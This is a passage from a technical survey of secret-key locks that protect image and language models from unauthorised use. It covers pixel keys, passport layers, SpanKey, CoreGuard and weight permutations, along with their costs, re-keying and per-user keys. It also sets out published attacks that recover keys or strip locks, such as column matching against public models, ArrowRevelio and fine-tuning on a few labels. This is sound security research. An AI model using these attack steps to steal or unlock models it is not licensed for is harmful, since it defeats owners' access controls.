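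*Passport layers* put the secret inside the network instead. Many networks multiply each channel of a layer's output by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *[Extended version] Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, replaced these learned numbers with ones calculated from a secret array, the passport P:

scale = average(W ∗ P₁), shift = average(W ∗ P₂)

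W stands for the layer's weights, ∗ for convolution, and P₁ and P₂ for the two parts of the passport. A wrong passport gives wrong scales and shifts, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to about 10%.

Fan and colleagues found that prediction on one graphics processor took 9% longer for AlexNet, an older and simpler network, and 13% longer for ResNet-18, which they summarise as about 10%. The extra time comes from recalculating the scales and shifts for every batch, although they depend only on the weights and the passport. A user could remove nearly all the overhead by calculating them once and storing them. As with reordered channels, this would also turn the protected model into an ordinary one that works without a passport.

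Computing on encrypted data is slower by several orders of magnitude. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but each operation adds noise to the encrypted values, so the program has to stop regularly for a slow refresh. In *NPUFHE* (2026), one CIFAR-10 image took 810.70 seconds to pass through ResNet-20 on an ordinary processor and 9.87 seconds on an AI accelerator, with 19 refreshes. *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026) reports 393.9 seconds on a processor and 190.8 seconds with help from a programmable chip. Fan and colleagues' unprotected ResNet-18, a larger network, took 1.71 seconds for a pass through CIFAR-10, or about 0.17 milliseconds per image if that pass covered the 10,000 test images.

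Processing many images together lowers the average time per image but does not shorten the wait for a result. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports 8.86 seconds per image for ResNet-20 in batches of 512, so a whole batch takes about 76 minutes.

| Method | Work added to one prediction | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 150,528 values moved | None ("negligible") |
| Stored pattern | 150,528 additions | None |
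| Small generator network | About 250 million multiplications | None; only a count of operations |
| Diffusion edit, five steps | Five steps of a large image model | None for ModelLock; at least 0.05 to 0.18 s, scaled from NVIDIA's timings |
| Passport layers | Scales and shifts recalculated | 9% to 13% longer |
| Encrypted input, for contrast | The whole network runs on encrypted numbers | 9.87 s on an accelerator, 810.70 s on a processor |

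The first four rows are for a 224 × 224 colour image, except for NVIDIA's timings, which are for 256 × 256. The last two times come from 32 × 32 images and different machines, so the table allows only order-of-magnitude comparisons.

Encrypted computation, like Fagan's scheme, protects the user's picture, not the model, whose weights stay unencrypted in *NPUFHE*.

### Accuracy, training and the round trip

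A fast method can still reduce accuracy. Shuffling with 4 × 4 tiles lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.29 points, and larger tiles lower it further, although the program moves the same number of values. Passport layers lower ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on CIFAR-100. Encrypted computation in *NPUFHE* is the slowest method here but lowers accuracy by only 0.20 points.

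The owner has to do the training, usually once for each key. Shuffling adds almost nothing to the training time. Fan and colleagues report that passport layers add 15% to 30%. They also describe two versions that need no passport for prediction, but these at least double the training time, and the distributed model then works for everyone. With ModelLock, the owner has to edit 95% of the pictures before training, which would take at least 17 to 61 hours on one A100 for a dataset the size of ImageNet, at the speeds estimated above. *Staining and Locking Computer Vision Models Without Retraining* (Sutton, 2025) describes a method that changes the weights of a finished model directly, with no retraining.

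Finally, sending the data adds time if the transformation runs on a different machine from the model, for instance because the owner keeps the key on a server. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) measures communication separately from computing because it depends so much on the network, and that separation is useful here too. Uncompressed, a processed 224 × 224 image is 150,528 bytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 megabits per second takes 0.12 seconds, about a thousand times the estimated time for the shuffle. Compression would help less than usual, because shuffling breaks up the smooth areas that make photographs easy to compress.

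Moving the key off the user's device can therefore add far more time than a shuffle itself takes. For a diffusion edit, the transfer takes about as long as the computing. Many phones would probably need a server for the edit anyway, because the editor has roughly a billion weights, over ten times as many as the vision transformer it protects. The owner could run the model on the server too, so the user sends a raw picture and receives only an answer. That removes the extra transfer, but the user can no longer run the model offline.

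## Keys for language models

A pixel's value measures brightness, so values of 120 and 121 look almost the same, and a network can still learn from a picture after a key has moved or inverted its values. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an arbitrary number, so tokens 120 and 121 may have nothing in common. Inverting the numbers would replace every token with an unrelated one. In *TextHide*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) gave this difference as one reason a method for disguising training pictures did not carry over to text.

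The nearest equivalent of a pixel key is a secret renumbering of the vocabulary. A language model's first layer, the embedding table, holds one row of numbers for each token. If the owner renumbers the tokens and reorders the rows to match, the model works exactly as before for anyone who knows the renumbering, with no retraining. But the contents of the rows stay the same. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) points out that an attacker can often identify the rows by comparing them with a public model's table.

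Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, therefore also disguise the weights with noise and secret matrices. A model of 671 billion weights lost at most 3.5% of its accuracy when disguised this way. They aim to hide a customer's text from the company that runs the model, so they tested attacks meant to recover text, but none meant to make the disguised weights work without the renumbering.

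A key can also be a separate token. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a scheme with secret authorisation tokens, whose embeddings come from a random number generator seeded with a hash of the token's text. If an attacker can only type guesses, the chance of guessing such a token in Q attempts is Q divided by the number of possible strings. But a thief who has the embedding table may be able to feed the token's stored embedding straight into the model without knowing the text.

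After the embedding table, the model works on lists of real numbers called hidden states. A key can reorder, rotate, scale or add to these numbers, much as it can shuffle a feature map in an image network. TextHide flips the signs of random entries in the vector that summarises a sentence, but does so to keep training data private. The two schemes below use hidden states to control access.

### Scrambling before the last layer

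Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, placed the lock just before the last layer, which turns the final hidden state h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. K-OTG multiplies h by a secret orthonormal matrix T, which rotates and mirrors vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them:

T = P · S · H(v₁) · H(v₂) · H(v₃), where H(v) = I − 2vvᵀ

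P reorders the entries of h, S flips some of their signs, and each H(v) mirrors the result along a random direction v. The inverse, T⁻¹, undoes these steps in reverse order. For each request, the program computes a new T from a server secret, the user's role and a random number.

Khan fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) on two copies of every example, one with a key in front of the question and one without. The model learns to give the answer when the key is present and to print a fixed block marker when it is absent. Each of three roles (general questions, code and mathematics) has its own key, which is an ordinary string of text. Each key unlocked its own role for at least 91% of prompts and another role for at most 10%.

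How much performance authorised users lose is harder to judge. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94.4% to 66.7%, while Qwen's rose from 35.0% to 40.0%, but each test used only about 20 examples. Khan also compared the locked models with the original ones, not with models fine-tuned on the same data without a lock, so the effect of the lock alone is unknown. Llama's speed fell by 41%, from 23.3 to 13.7 tokens per second, which Khan attributes to an unoptimised program.

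Without a key, every text-quality score was zero. This mainly shows that the program's check works, because the program returns the block marker to unauthorised users without generating any text.

It is also doubtful that the scrambling protects the weights. Khan's main formula applies only T⁻¹ for key holders, which would scramble their hidden states too. But according to the appendix, T and T⁻¹ cancel, and the results fit this, since all six test prompts gave identical answers under five different random numbers. Authorised requests therefore run on an unscrambled model. The weights can't depend on T, because they stay fixed while T changes with every request.

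A thief who copies the files can leave out T. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass T and did not test removing it. The remaining obstacle is that the model was trained to print the block marker when the key is missing, which makes the key equivalent to a password in the prompt. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 experiments in which Greenblatt and colleagues recovered abilities locked behind such a password by fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations.

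### A secret pattern with a new key for every call

Yan's SpanKey also uses a new key for every call, but trains the weights to depend on a pattern that all valid keys share. The secret is a matrix B with m rows of d numbers, where d is the length of the hidden state and m is much smaller, usually 8 or 16. For each call, the program draws m random coefficients α and computes the key as a weighted sum of the rows:

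k = αᵀB

If B has the rows (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), and α is (0.5, 2), the key is (0.5, 2, 1, −2). In every key made from this B, the third number is twice the first, and the fourth is the second with its sign reversed. All the keys with this pattern form the span of B. A random vector almost never lies in this span. For m = 16 and d = 768, the number of entries in a hidden state of GPT-2 small, a random vector has on average 98% of its squared length outside the span.

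The program injects the key into a hidden state by addition or multiplication:

- addition: h′ = h + γk
- multiplication: h′ = h ⊙ (1 + γ tanh(k))

γ sets the strength, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.5, multiplication scales each entry by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. In most experiments, Yan multiplies at two points, after the embedding and about halfway through the network.

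### Key absorption and the reject class

Yan first trained networks only with correct keys and an ordinary loss, as MaungMaung and Kiya had done for pixel shuffling. With multiplication, a ResNet-18 then reached 90.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the right key and 90.1% with a wrong one. Yan calls this failure key absorption, meaning that the network has learned to ignore the key. With addition, accuracy fell to 31.7% with a wrong key but was 84.4% both with the right key and with none, so a thief could use the model by leaving the key out.

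To explain absorption, Yan considers the lead M that the right class's score has over a rival's. A key changes this lead by roughly γuᵀk, where u describes how strongly the later layers respond to changes in the hidden state. If σ is the length of u, a random wrong key puts the rival ahead with probability

Φ(−M / (γσ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With M = 2 and γσ = 1, the probability is about 2.3%. Halving σ reduces it to about 0.003%.

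Training only with correct keys does not stop σ from shrinking, because it never penalises the model for answering correctly under a wrong key. It probably also encourages the shrinking, since a key that changes at every step acts as noise on the hidden state, and a network can become more accurate by filtering out noise. A fixed pixel shuffle isn't noise, which may be why the same kind of training often worked with it.

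The remedy is to train on wrong keys as well, with an added penalty. Yan compared three penalties on CIFAR-10, all with multiplication:

| Training with wrong keys | Right key | Wrong key | No key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| Make the class probabilities even | 79.2% | 64.4% | 47.8% |
| Keep the right class's score below its score with the right key | 90.1% | 88.8% | 77.1% |
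| Choose an added reject class | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training the model to output equal probabilities conflicts with the main task, because the same layers must produce confident predictions with one key and uniform ones with another. The reject class largely avoids this conflict, because training only has to raise one extra score above the other ten and can leave the order of those ten unchanged.

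As with ModelLock's extra class, the zeros in the table don't show how often the right class came second.

Yan also ran a control in which right and wrong keys were both plain random vectors. Accuracy was 89.5% with right keys and 89.4% with wrong ones, and the network never chose the reject class. Yan concludes that the span is necessary. But both kinds of key in this control came from the same distribution, so the network had no way to tell them apart. Some other detectable pattern might work as well as a span.

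### Results on GPT-2 and Qwen

The reject class also works in language models that classify text. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, GPT-2 (124 million weights) reached 90.1% accuracy with the right key, and Qwen2.5 (500 million) reached 94.5%. Both rejected every review when the key was wrong. Qwen2.5 needed a weaker key and a smaller penalty because the two training goals interfered with each other in early runs.

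Yan trained GPT-2 to give every token the same probability when the key is missing, because a model that writes text has no list of classes to which an owner could add a reject class. The measure is perplexity, e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 14 means the next token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 14 equally likely tokens.

| Strength γ | Right key | Wrong key | No key |
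|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.87 | 13.87 | 13.87 |
| 0.5 | 13.99 | 39,579 | 40,864 |
| 1.0 | 14.77 | 38,358 | 42,263 |
| 2.0 | 17.39 | 20,194 | 42,248 |

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a perplexity of about 40,000 is close to random guessing. At γ = 0.01, the model absorbed the key completely. On these figures, γ = 0.5 looks better than 1.0, the setting Yan considers best, because it reduces performance less for authorised users and slightly more for users with wrong keys.

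These results show that the locked model is useless as it stands, but they don't measure how much work a thief would need to repair it. Yan ran all the attacks on a small image network trained on MNIST, with a reject class and m = 8.

### Removing the gate with 50 labels

An attacker who knows B can use any coefficients α. One random key from the span of B gave 99.2% accuracy, and 300 more guesses or 300 optimisation steps raised this by at most 0.1 percentage points. Changing α at every call therefore adds no protection once an attacker knows B.

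The attacker may not need B, because m recorded keys are enough to reveal its span if none is a weighted sum of the others. In the example with four numbers, two keys would be enough. If keys are injected by addition, a pair attack on the hidden state would supply them. Yan assumes that B and the details of the injection stay secret, and did not test whether an attacker could recover the span this way.

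Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, exploited the same structure in another protection scheme, in which a trusted execution environment hides data with random masks. To save time, it makes each mask by combining masks from a small fixed set. The results look new each time but always lie in the span of that set. Saini and colleagues used this to recover the secrets of a layer in an 8-billion-weight Llama model in about six minutes, and report that the attack scales to a 405-billion-weight model.

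A thief with only the weights of the MNIST model can run it without injecting anything, but the model then rejects 99.2% of the images. Retraining works much better. Yan replaced the 11-output last layer with one that kept only the ten real classes, then trained for ten passes over a few labelled images.

| Labelled images | Stolen model, last layer retrained | Stolen model, all layers retrained | New model |
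|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 64.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 500 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 88.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

The last column gives the comparison missing from the retraining tests on pixel-shuffling models. With 50 images, about five of each digit, the stolen weights give the thief an advantage of 33 percentage points.

One set of weights serves every call, so the earlier layers must keep the features that authorised users need for recognising digits. To block a call, the reject class only has to outscore the ten real classes at the output. Retraining the last layer alone worked as well as retraining the whole model, which shows that the earlier layers still separated the digits without a key.

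Another of Yan's tests suggests the same. Without a key, the model rejected 81.7% of the images, classified 18.3% correctly, and gave practically no wrong answers. If the right digit ranks second on many of the rejected images, a thief could recover much of the accuracy without any labels by deleting the reject class. Yan does not report accuracy after this step alone.

Yan also cut the network after its first layer and trained a new classifier on that layer's output. With 50 images, this reached 58.8%, less than a new model did. Yan takes this as a sign that the key had contaminated the early features, but did not test whether an unprotected network cut at the same point might do just as badly. A thief who has all the layers also has no reason to cut the network.

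### From MNIST to larger models

The figure of 50 labels probably doesn't apply to large models. MNIST is an easy task, and without the reject class, Yan's MNIST networks scored at least 99.1% with the right key, a wrong key or none, so their features hardly depended on the key. Features may depend on the key more in a harder task, and restoring a general language model would mean recovering far more abilities than telling ten digits apart.

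The reason the attack worked is more likely to apply to language models. If a lock mainly changes the final decision, the layers before it remain useful. Greenblatt and colleagues' results with passwords support this. A thief can also find data more easily for a model that predicts text, because every sentence supplies its own correct answers.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CoreGuard*, make a similar point about position. If the lock is at the first or last layer, an attacker has to retrain only one layer. They put theirs in the middle. The owner chooses a secret permutation π and reorders the weights in the second half of the model, so that those layers work only on a reordered hidden state. For a weight matrix W, the stored version is πᵀW, and

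(xπ)(πᵀW) = xW

The reorderings cancel, so the result matches the original model's. Trusted hardware applies π once, halfway through, and each later layer passes on its output in the new order. The model needs no retraining, and its accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point.

Li and colleagues tested four language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Direct use without the hardware gave 0% accuracy on every task. They then gave the attacker the full training set for each task. These are the results of retraining the largest model, LLaMA3-8B:

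| Task | Unprotected weights | Locked weights | Architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 53.07% | 6.22% | 4.05% |
| Database queries | 40.04% | 1.08% | 0.22% |
| Medical questions | 77.00% | 11.00% | 10.50% |
| Reading comprehension | 75.91% | 10.01% | 9.71% |

The attacker gained little more from the locked weights than from the model's published design alone. This is much stronger evidence than Yan's that a lock on a language model can work, though the attacker had data only for the target task. An attacker with a large amount of ordinary text could try to repair the model's general abilities before training it on that task.

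Li and colleagues also argue that nobody could guess π, because it can take 4,096! forms in this model. As with pixel keys, the number of possibilities rules out only blind guessing. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on a scheme that shuffles a model's stored intermediate results to hide the user's text. A prompt that repeats one token reduces the b! possible orders of a block of b rows to as few as b distinguishable ones. The attack recovered every token, though not always its position, on eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

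El Feghali and colleagues lock only some of a model's abilities. Anyone can run their released weights as an ordinary language model. The key is a list of swaps between attention heads and between neurons in different layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. Making these swaps gives the model extra abilities. The owner has to train the model with the weights in both arrangements from the start, which can add as little as 5% to the computation.

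In one experiment, a model with 180 million weights learned 400 invented biographies in the keyed arrangement. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it. An attacker who fine-tuned the public arrangement on half the biographies recovered nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes. This is a good test for facts, since one invented biography gives no clue to another. It is less informative about skills, which an attacker can teach the model again with suitable examples.

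The key also behaves more like a cipher key than most image keys do, in that recall stayed near zero until an attacker had more than 90% of the correct swaps. However, El Feghali and colleagues report this result for exact answers and single tokens. The loss might start to fall with far fewer correct swaps, which would be enough to guide a search. They did not test a systematic search for the swaps, and they acknowledge that an attacker can identify some of the affected positions from the weights. Their largest model has 650 million weights.

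Some recent locks are for services that keep their model weights private. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) attaches adapters that make a model refuse, for example, mathematics or coding requests until the customer pays. In tests, the model refused every locked request, and attacks on the lock succeeded less than 5% of the time. But the adapters add refusal to a model that already has these abilities, so a thief who obtains the original weights can use the abilities without unlocking the model.

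## Changing the key

Owners replace keys on a schedule or when somebody may have seen one. Most of the schemes described so far then require retraining the model and replacing every installed copy.

MaungMaung and Kiya trained their CIFAR-10 models for 200 passes through the data, and each new key would require another run of that length. A ModelLock owner would also have to edit 95% of the training pictures again. The new weights must then reach every device. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, or 100 megabytes, so sending a new version to 10,000 devices would take a terabyte of data transfer. Each device must also switch key and weights together, because a new key doesn't work with old weights.

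An owner could save time by starting from the old protected model and retraining it briefly with the new key. But this is the same procedure as the fine-tuning attack, except that the owner has all the training data. A scheme that makes this retraining quick for the owner probably makes it quick for a thief too.

### Building the key into the first layer

The owner can change the key for some models without retraining them. The simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If a new key reorders the values, the owner can reorder the weights to match, and the sum stays the same.

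*Protection of SVM Model with Secret Key from Unauthorized Access* (Iijima, AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021) uses a related property to protect support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. These depend only on distances or products between inputs, and shuffling changes neither. The model recognised the faces of 38 people with 97.57% accuracy, both without protection and with the right key. On raw images, the protected model's accuracy was about 3%, close to guessing. The protected model was still trained on processed images.

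Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022), in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, went further and added the key after training. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and writes the values of each patch as a list x. Its first layer turns every patch into a new list of numbers:

Wx + b

W is a matrix of weights with one column for each position in the patch, and b is a list of constants. If the tiles that the key acts on are the same size as the patches, a shuffle is also a matrix multiplication, x′ = Px, where P has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ puts the values back in order, so PᵀP leaves every list unchanged. The owner replaces W with WPᵀ, and the layer then computes

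(WPᵀ)x′ + b = WPᵀPx + b = Wx + b

The output is the same as before, so every later layer gives the same results. The owner only has to reorder the columns of W.

Suppose a patch has three values, x = (5, 1, 4), and one row of W is (2, −1, 3). The output without b is 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 21. A key that moves the last value to the front gives x′ = (4, 5, 1). The old row would now give 6, but reordering the row in the same way, to (3, 2, −1), gives 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 21 again.

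The owner can cancel inversion in a similar way, by changing the sign of the matching column of W. This works because Kiya and colleagues first rescale each value from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, by computing 2x − 1. An inverted value 1 − x then becomes 2(1 − x) − 1 = −(2x − 1), so inversion only changes the sign. Without the rescaling, the owner would also have to add that column's original values to b.

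The key can also move whole patches around the image. A vision transformer adds a list of numbers to each patch to mark its place, and otherwise ignores the order of the patches. Reordering these lists to match the key therefore cancels the effect of the move.

To replace an old key P₁ with a new key P₂, the owner multiplies the protected matrix by P₁P₂ᵀ:

(WP₁ᵀ)(P₁P₂ᵀ) = WP₂ᵀ

Changing the key this way takes a fraction of a second and needs no data. In the common base size of the vision transformer, the first matrix and the position table hold about 740,000 of the model's 86 million numbers, so an update would be about 3 megabytes instead of 340.

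Kiya and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Accuracy was 99.03% with the right key, the same as without protection. On raw images it was 9.06%, about the rate of guessing. When MaungMaung and Kiya trained a ResNet-18 on images shuffled in tiles of the same size, its accuracy fell to 77.24%. The key space of the new method, with all three operations, is about 8,237 bits.

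### Why convolutions and FFX don't allow this

The small filters of an ordinary convolution cross tile borders, so the same weight is applied to a different position in the tile each time the filter moves. After a shuffle, each position would need its own correction, but the filter has only one set of weights. Inversion can't be corrected either, because the same weight would need a positive sign at some positions and a negative sign at others.

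A convolution whose filter is the size of a tile and moves one tile at a time doesn't have this problem. The first layer of a vision transformer is a convolution of this kind.

FFX fails even when tiles and patches match. Matrix multiplication can move, scale and add values, but it can't reverse FFX's arbitrary table of substitutions. The model would need the reverse table in front of its first layer, and anyone who stole the model would also get the table.

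### Reading the key from a public model

The method takes little computation because the key affects only a small part of the model, which also makes the key easier to recover. Few owners train a vision transformer from scratch. Kiya and colleagues fine-tuned one that had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a large public collection of photographs. If fine-tuning changes the first layer only slightly, a thief can compare each column of the stolen matrix with every column of the public model's matrix. The best match shows where the key moved that position, and a match with the opposite sign shows that the key inverted it. Each matrix has 768 columns, so this takes 589,824 comparisons, however many bits the key has.

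The thief may not need the key. Every layer after the first is the same as in the unprotected model, so the thief can replace the keyed matrix and position table with the public ones and feed in raw images. If fine-tuning barely changed those parts, the model should work almost as well as the original. Kiya and colleagues tested raw images and 100 random keys, but they did not test either of these attacks. They intended the owner to give the keyed model to an untrusted cloud company and the key to the customer. A company that recovered the key could also unscramble the customer's images.

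Published attacks on other schemes suggest that the comparison would work. In these schemes, a trusted execution environment keeps a secret permutation, and an ordinary graphics processor does most of the computing with permuted weights. The attacker can read everything on the graphics processor. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) describes an attack on one such scheme, ShadowNet, which also adds noise to the weights. The attacker removes the noise, then finds each filter's position by looking for the nearest filter in the same layer of the public model.

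Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, turned this idea into a general attack called ArrowMatch. It treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow and compares directions, because reordering the columns or multiplying them by positive numbers doesn't change their directions. They measured how far fine-tuning turns the arrows using cosine distance, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for a right angle. A fine-tuned column was 0.0006 from its own original, 0.7999 from the next closest column and 0.9951 from a random one, so an attacker is very unlikely to match a column to the wrong original.

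ArrowMatch correctly matched more than 98% of columns. The attacker then estimated the length of each column from the public model and trained briefly on less than 1% of the usual training data. Against five protection schemes, the resulting copies scored on average 1.67 times as high as copies made only by querying the model. With no weights protected, the ratio was 1.70.

This weakens the evidence for CoreGuard, whose locked weights gave an attacker little benefit when Li and colleagues retrained them. Wang, Dong and colleagues did not attack CoreGuard separately, because they consider its permutation the same as that of TransLinkGuard, one of the five schemes they broke. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) helps to explain the difference, because it found that retraining from disguised weights gave worse results than retraining from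 the public model. A test that only retrains the locked weights can therefore make a lock look strong even when the weights can be recovered. The paper's attack, Collapse, recovered the weights first and reached 1.45 times the score of a query-only attack, compared with 1.46 times for unprotected weights.

The answer in *Game of Arrows* was a new disguise, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. It replaces each column w with

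pw + qv

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and v is a secret arrow that all the columns of a matrix share. It then shuffles the columns. ArrowMatch did little better against this than an attacker who can only send queries.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the shared arrow was the weak point, using an attack called ArrowRevelio. Because every disguised column contains some multiple of v, the columns vary far more along v than in any other direction, so a standard calculation can find v. The attacker removes that direction from both the disguised and the public columns, pairs up what is left, and then estimates p and q for each column. On six models, the attack recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order. A rebuilt vision transformer had 90.78% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.37% for the original.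 The attack needs no labelled data or queries, and took about 12 seconds on BERT, a small language model.

Using more secret arrows helps, but the trusted hardware has to do more arithmetic. With 512 arrows, it does about as much as if it ran the protected layers itself. The rebuilt BERT then agreed with the original on 48.05% of film reviews, no better than chance when there are two possible answers, but the attacker still recovered 99.98% of the hidden order.

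### How much training hides the key

All these comparisons require the public model that the disguised model started from. When Liu and colleagues compared a disguised GPT-2 with a GPT-2 that someone else had trained separately, they recovered only 0.09% of the order. But an attacker can easily tell whether a guess is right. Liu and colleagues scored each candidate by how clearly the best match for a column stood out from the second best. The true starting point scored 0.805, and the separately trained model scored 0.009.

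Further training can also break the link. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) studies language models that work on text disguised by a secret rotation, which mixes all the numbers in a list instead of reordering them. Attacks that tried to match the model's weights to public ones grew weaker as fine-tuning continued and ended close to random. A shuffle is probably harder to hide this way, because an attacker can match its columns one at a time and get most of them right, while a rotation has to be worked out as a whole. The figures in *Game of Arrows* come from ordinary fine-tuning runs of 3 to 10 passes, which clearly weren't enough to break the link.

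An owner could instead train the first layer from a random start, so no public version of it exists. This would stop the direct comparison, but some information about the key might remain. A trained first layer tends to give neighbouring pixels similar weights, so a thief could look for the arrangement of columns in which the weights change most smoothly from each pixel to the next. Nobody has tested this on a keyed vision transformer.

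Re-keying creates another pair of files to compare. If the owner only reorders the first layer, the old and new versions contain the same columns in different orders. Anyone with both files can match the columns exactly, without a public model, and work out P₁P₂ᵀ, which relates the old key to the new one. Someone who also has the old key can then calculate the new key. This works even if the owner chooses the two keys independently, as Barker and Barker require. A former user who kept the old key and the old file could therefore unlock every later version they obtain.

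### ADALOC: updating the model through its key

Owners also update models for reasons unrelated to keys, such as new data or a new task. Wang and colleagues point out in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that these updates can break a lock. Their system, ADALOC, uses a small set of influential weights as the key and is designed to keep working after such updates.

To choose the key, ADALOC adds up the absolute values of the weights in each neuron or filter and takes the 5% with the largest sums. The locked file has zeros in their place. When the owner updates the model, training changes only the weights in the key. The owner then sends authorised users a new key, and the large locked file on their machines doesn't change.

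Training 5% of the weights is enough if they are chosen well. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-152 reached 88.88% accuracy with a well-chosen 5%, compared with 87.35% when every weight was trained. It reached 28.57% with a random 5% and 10.31% with the 5% that had the smallest sums.

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues locked a ResNet-152 that classified handwritten digits, then adapted it to other image sets. They repeated this with three earlier locks that also act on the weights. AdvParams alters chosen weights, NNSplitter moves a small block of them into a secret file, and CoreLocker disables influential channels.

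| Lock | CIFAR-10: with key | CIFAR-10: without key | CIFAR-100: with key | CIFAR-100: without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 94.27% | 91.80% | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 94.27% | 93.40% | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 94.27% | 80.07% | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| ADALOC | 91.26% | 10.00% | 88.88% | 1.02% |

After adaptation, the three older locks hardly restrict anyone. Fine-tuning the whole network probably adjusted the remaining weights so that the model works without the locked ones. An owner could lock the model again after each update, but would have to redistribute the whole file, which ADALOC avoids.

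Wang and colleagues did not test keys that act on inputs, so their results provide little evidence about such keys. An input key should survive an update more easily, since the owner can process the new training images with the same key.

Wang and colleagues also let an attacker fine-tune the locked model on 20% of the training data. The attacker reached at most 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.1% on CIFAR-100. These low figures probably reflect a poor attack. MaungMaung and Kiya's attacker reached 87.06% on a pixel-inverting model with the same amount of CIFAR-10 data (10,000 images).

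A better attack would start from the public model. The image models in these tests began with public ImageNet weights, and ADALOC's updates leave 95% of the weights unchanged. A thief can see which weights are missing, because they are zero, and can fill them in from the public download. The result would be roughly the public model, which anyone can download for free. By that standard ADALOC protects well, but only because the locked file contains little worth stealing. Nearly everything the owner added, and so most of what an owner would want to protect, is in the key, which is about 3 million numbers for a ResNet-152.

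Wang and colleagues list rotation and revocation as future work, but they suggest that a new key after every update stops an exposed key from working on later versions. This is only partly true. The other 95% of the weights never change, so an old key works with every copy of the locked file, including one installed today. It restores the version of the model it came from, which lacks only the later improvements.

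Choosing different weights as the new key would create another problem, because the new locked file would have to include weights that were secret before. Anyone who kept the old file could then use each file to fill in weights missing from the other. If the owner picked a random half of the most influential 10% of weights each time, each file would lack 5% of the model, but on average two files together would lack only 2.5% and three would lack 1.25%.

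### What a new key can repair

Changing the key helps most when the key has leaked but the model has not. The owner trains or reorders the model for a new key and replaces every installed copy. Whoever has the old key then has no model to use it on, unless an old copy remains on a backup disk or a forgotten device. The owner should also test the old key on the new model. On CIFAR-10, models that used inversion with 16 × 16 tiles averaged 88.27% accuracy with wrong keys, so the old key would probably still work. A model retrained from the old weights may also keep some of its ability to use the old key.

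If **the model has leaked but the key is safe**, changing the key doesn't affect the stolen copy, which still needs the old key. The old key therefore remains useful to the thief after the owner stops using it. Once every legitimate installation has moved to the new key, the owner can destroy the old one so that it can't leak. The thief can still try to recover the old key from the weights or retrain the model to work without it, and has unlimited time for both.

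If **both the model and its key have leaked**, the thief can keep using the old pair indefinitely, without the owner's server or any later update. Changing a cipher's key likewise doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and can decrypt. A new key can protect only what is new in later versions of the model. If the owner has only reordered the first layer, the thief loses nothing by keeping the old copy. But if the owner has spent a year improving the model, the new key protects that year's work, as long as the thief can't use the old pair to work out the new key.

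## Giving keys to many users

Suppose an owner gives the same key to 1,000 users, each of whom has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. If the leaks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one within a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over three years it is 95%. The owner cannot tell from the leaked key whose copy it was, and can respond only by changing the key for everyone.

Giving each user a separate key doesn't lower the 63%, because if all 1,000 keys unlock the same model, a thief still needs only one careless user. Separate keys help after a leak, because the owner may be able to tell whose key it was and end that user's access without disturbing the other 999. Few of the schemes described so far attempt this. K-OTG has several keys, but uses them to separate kinds of question rather than users.

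### One model for each user

An owner can train a separate protected model for each customer, as Xu and colleagues do in *IDEA*. Each model responds to a key that names the owner and the customer, such as "Alice-Bob". All customers receive the same encoder, the network that hides the key in their pictures, so only the keys are secret. Customers can prove they have a licence by sending the owner an encoded picture instead of the key, and the owner's decoder then extracts the key from the picture.

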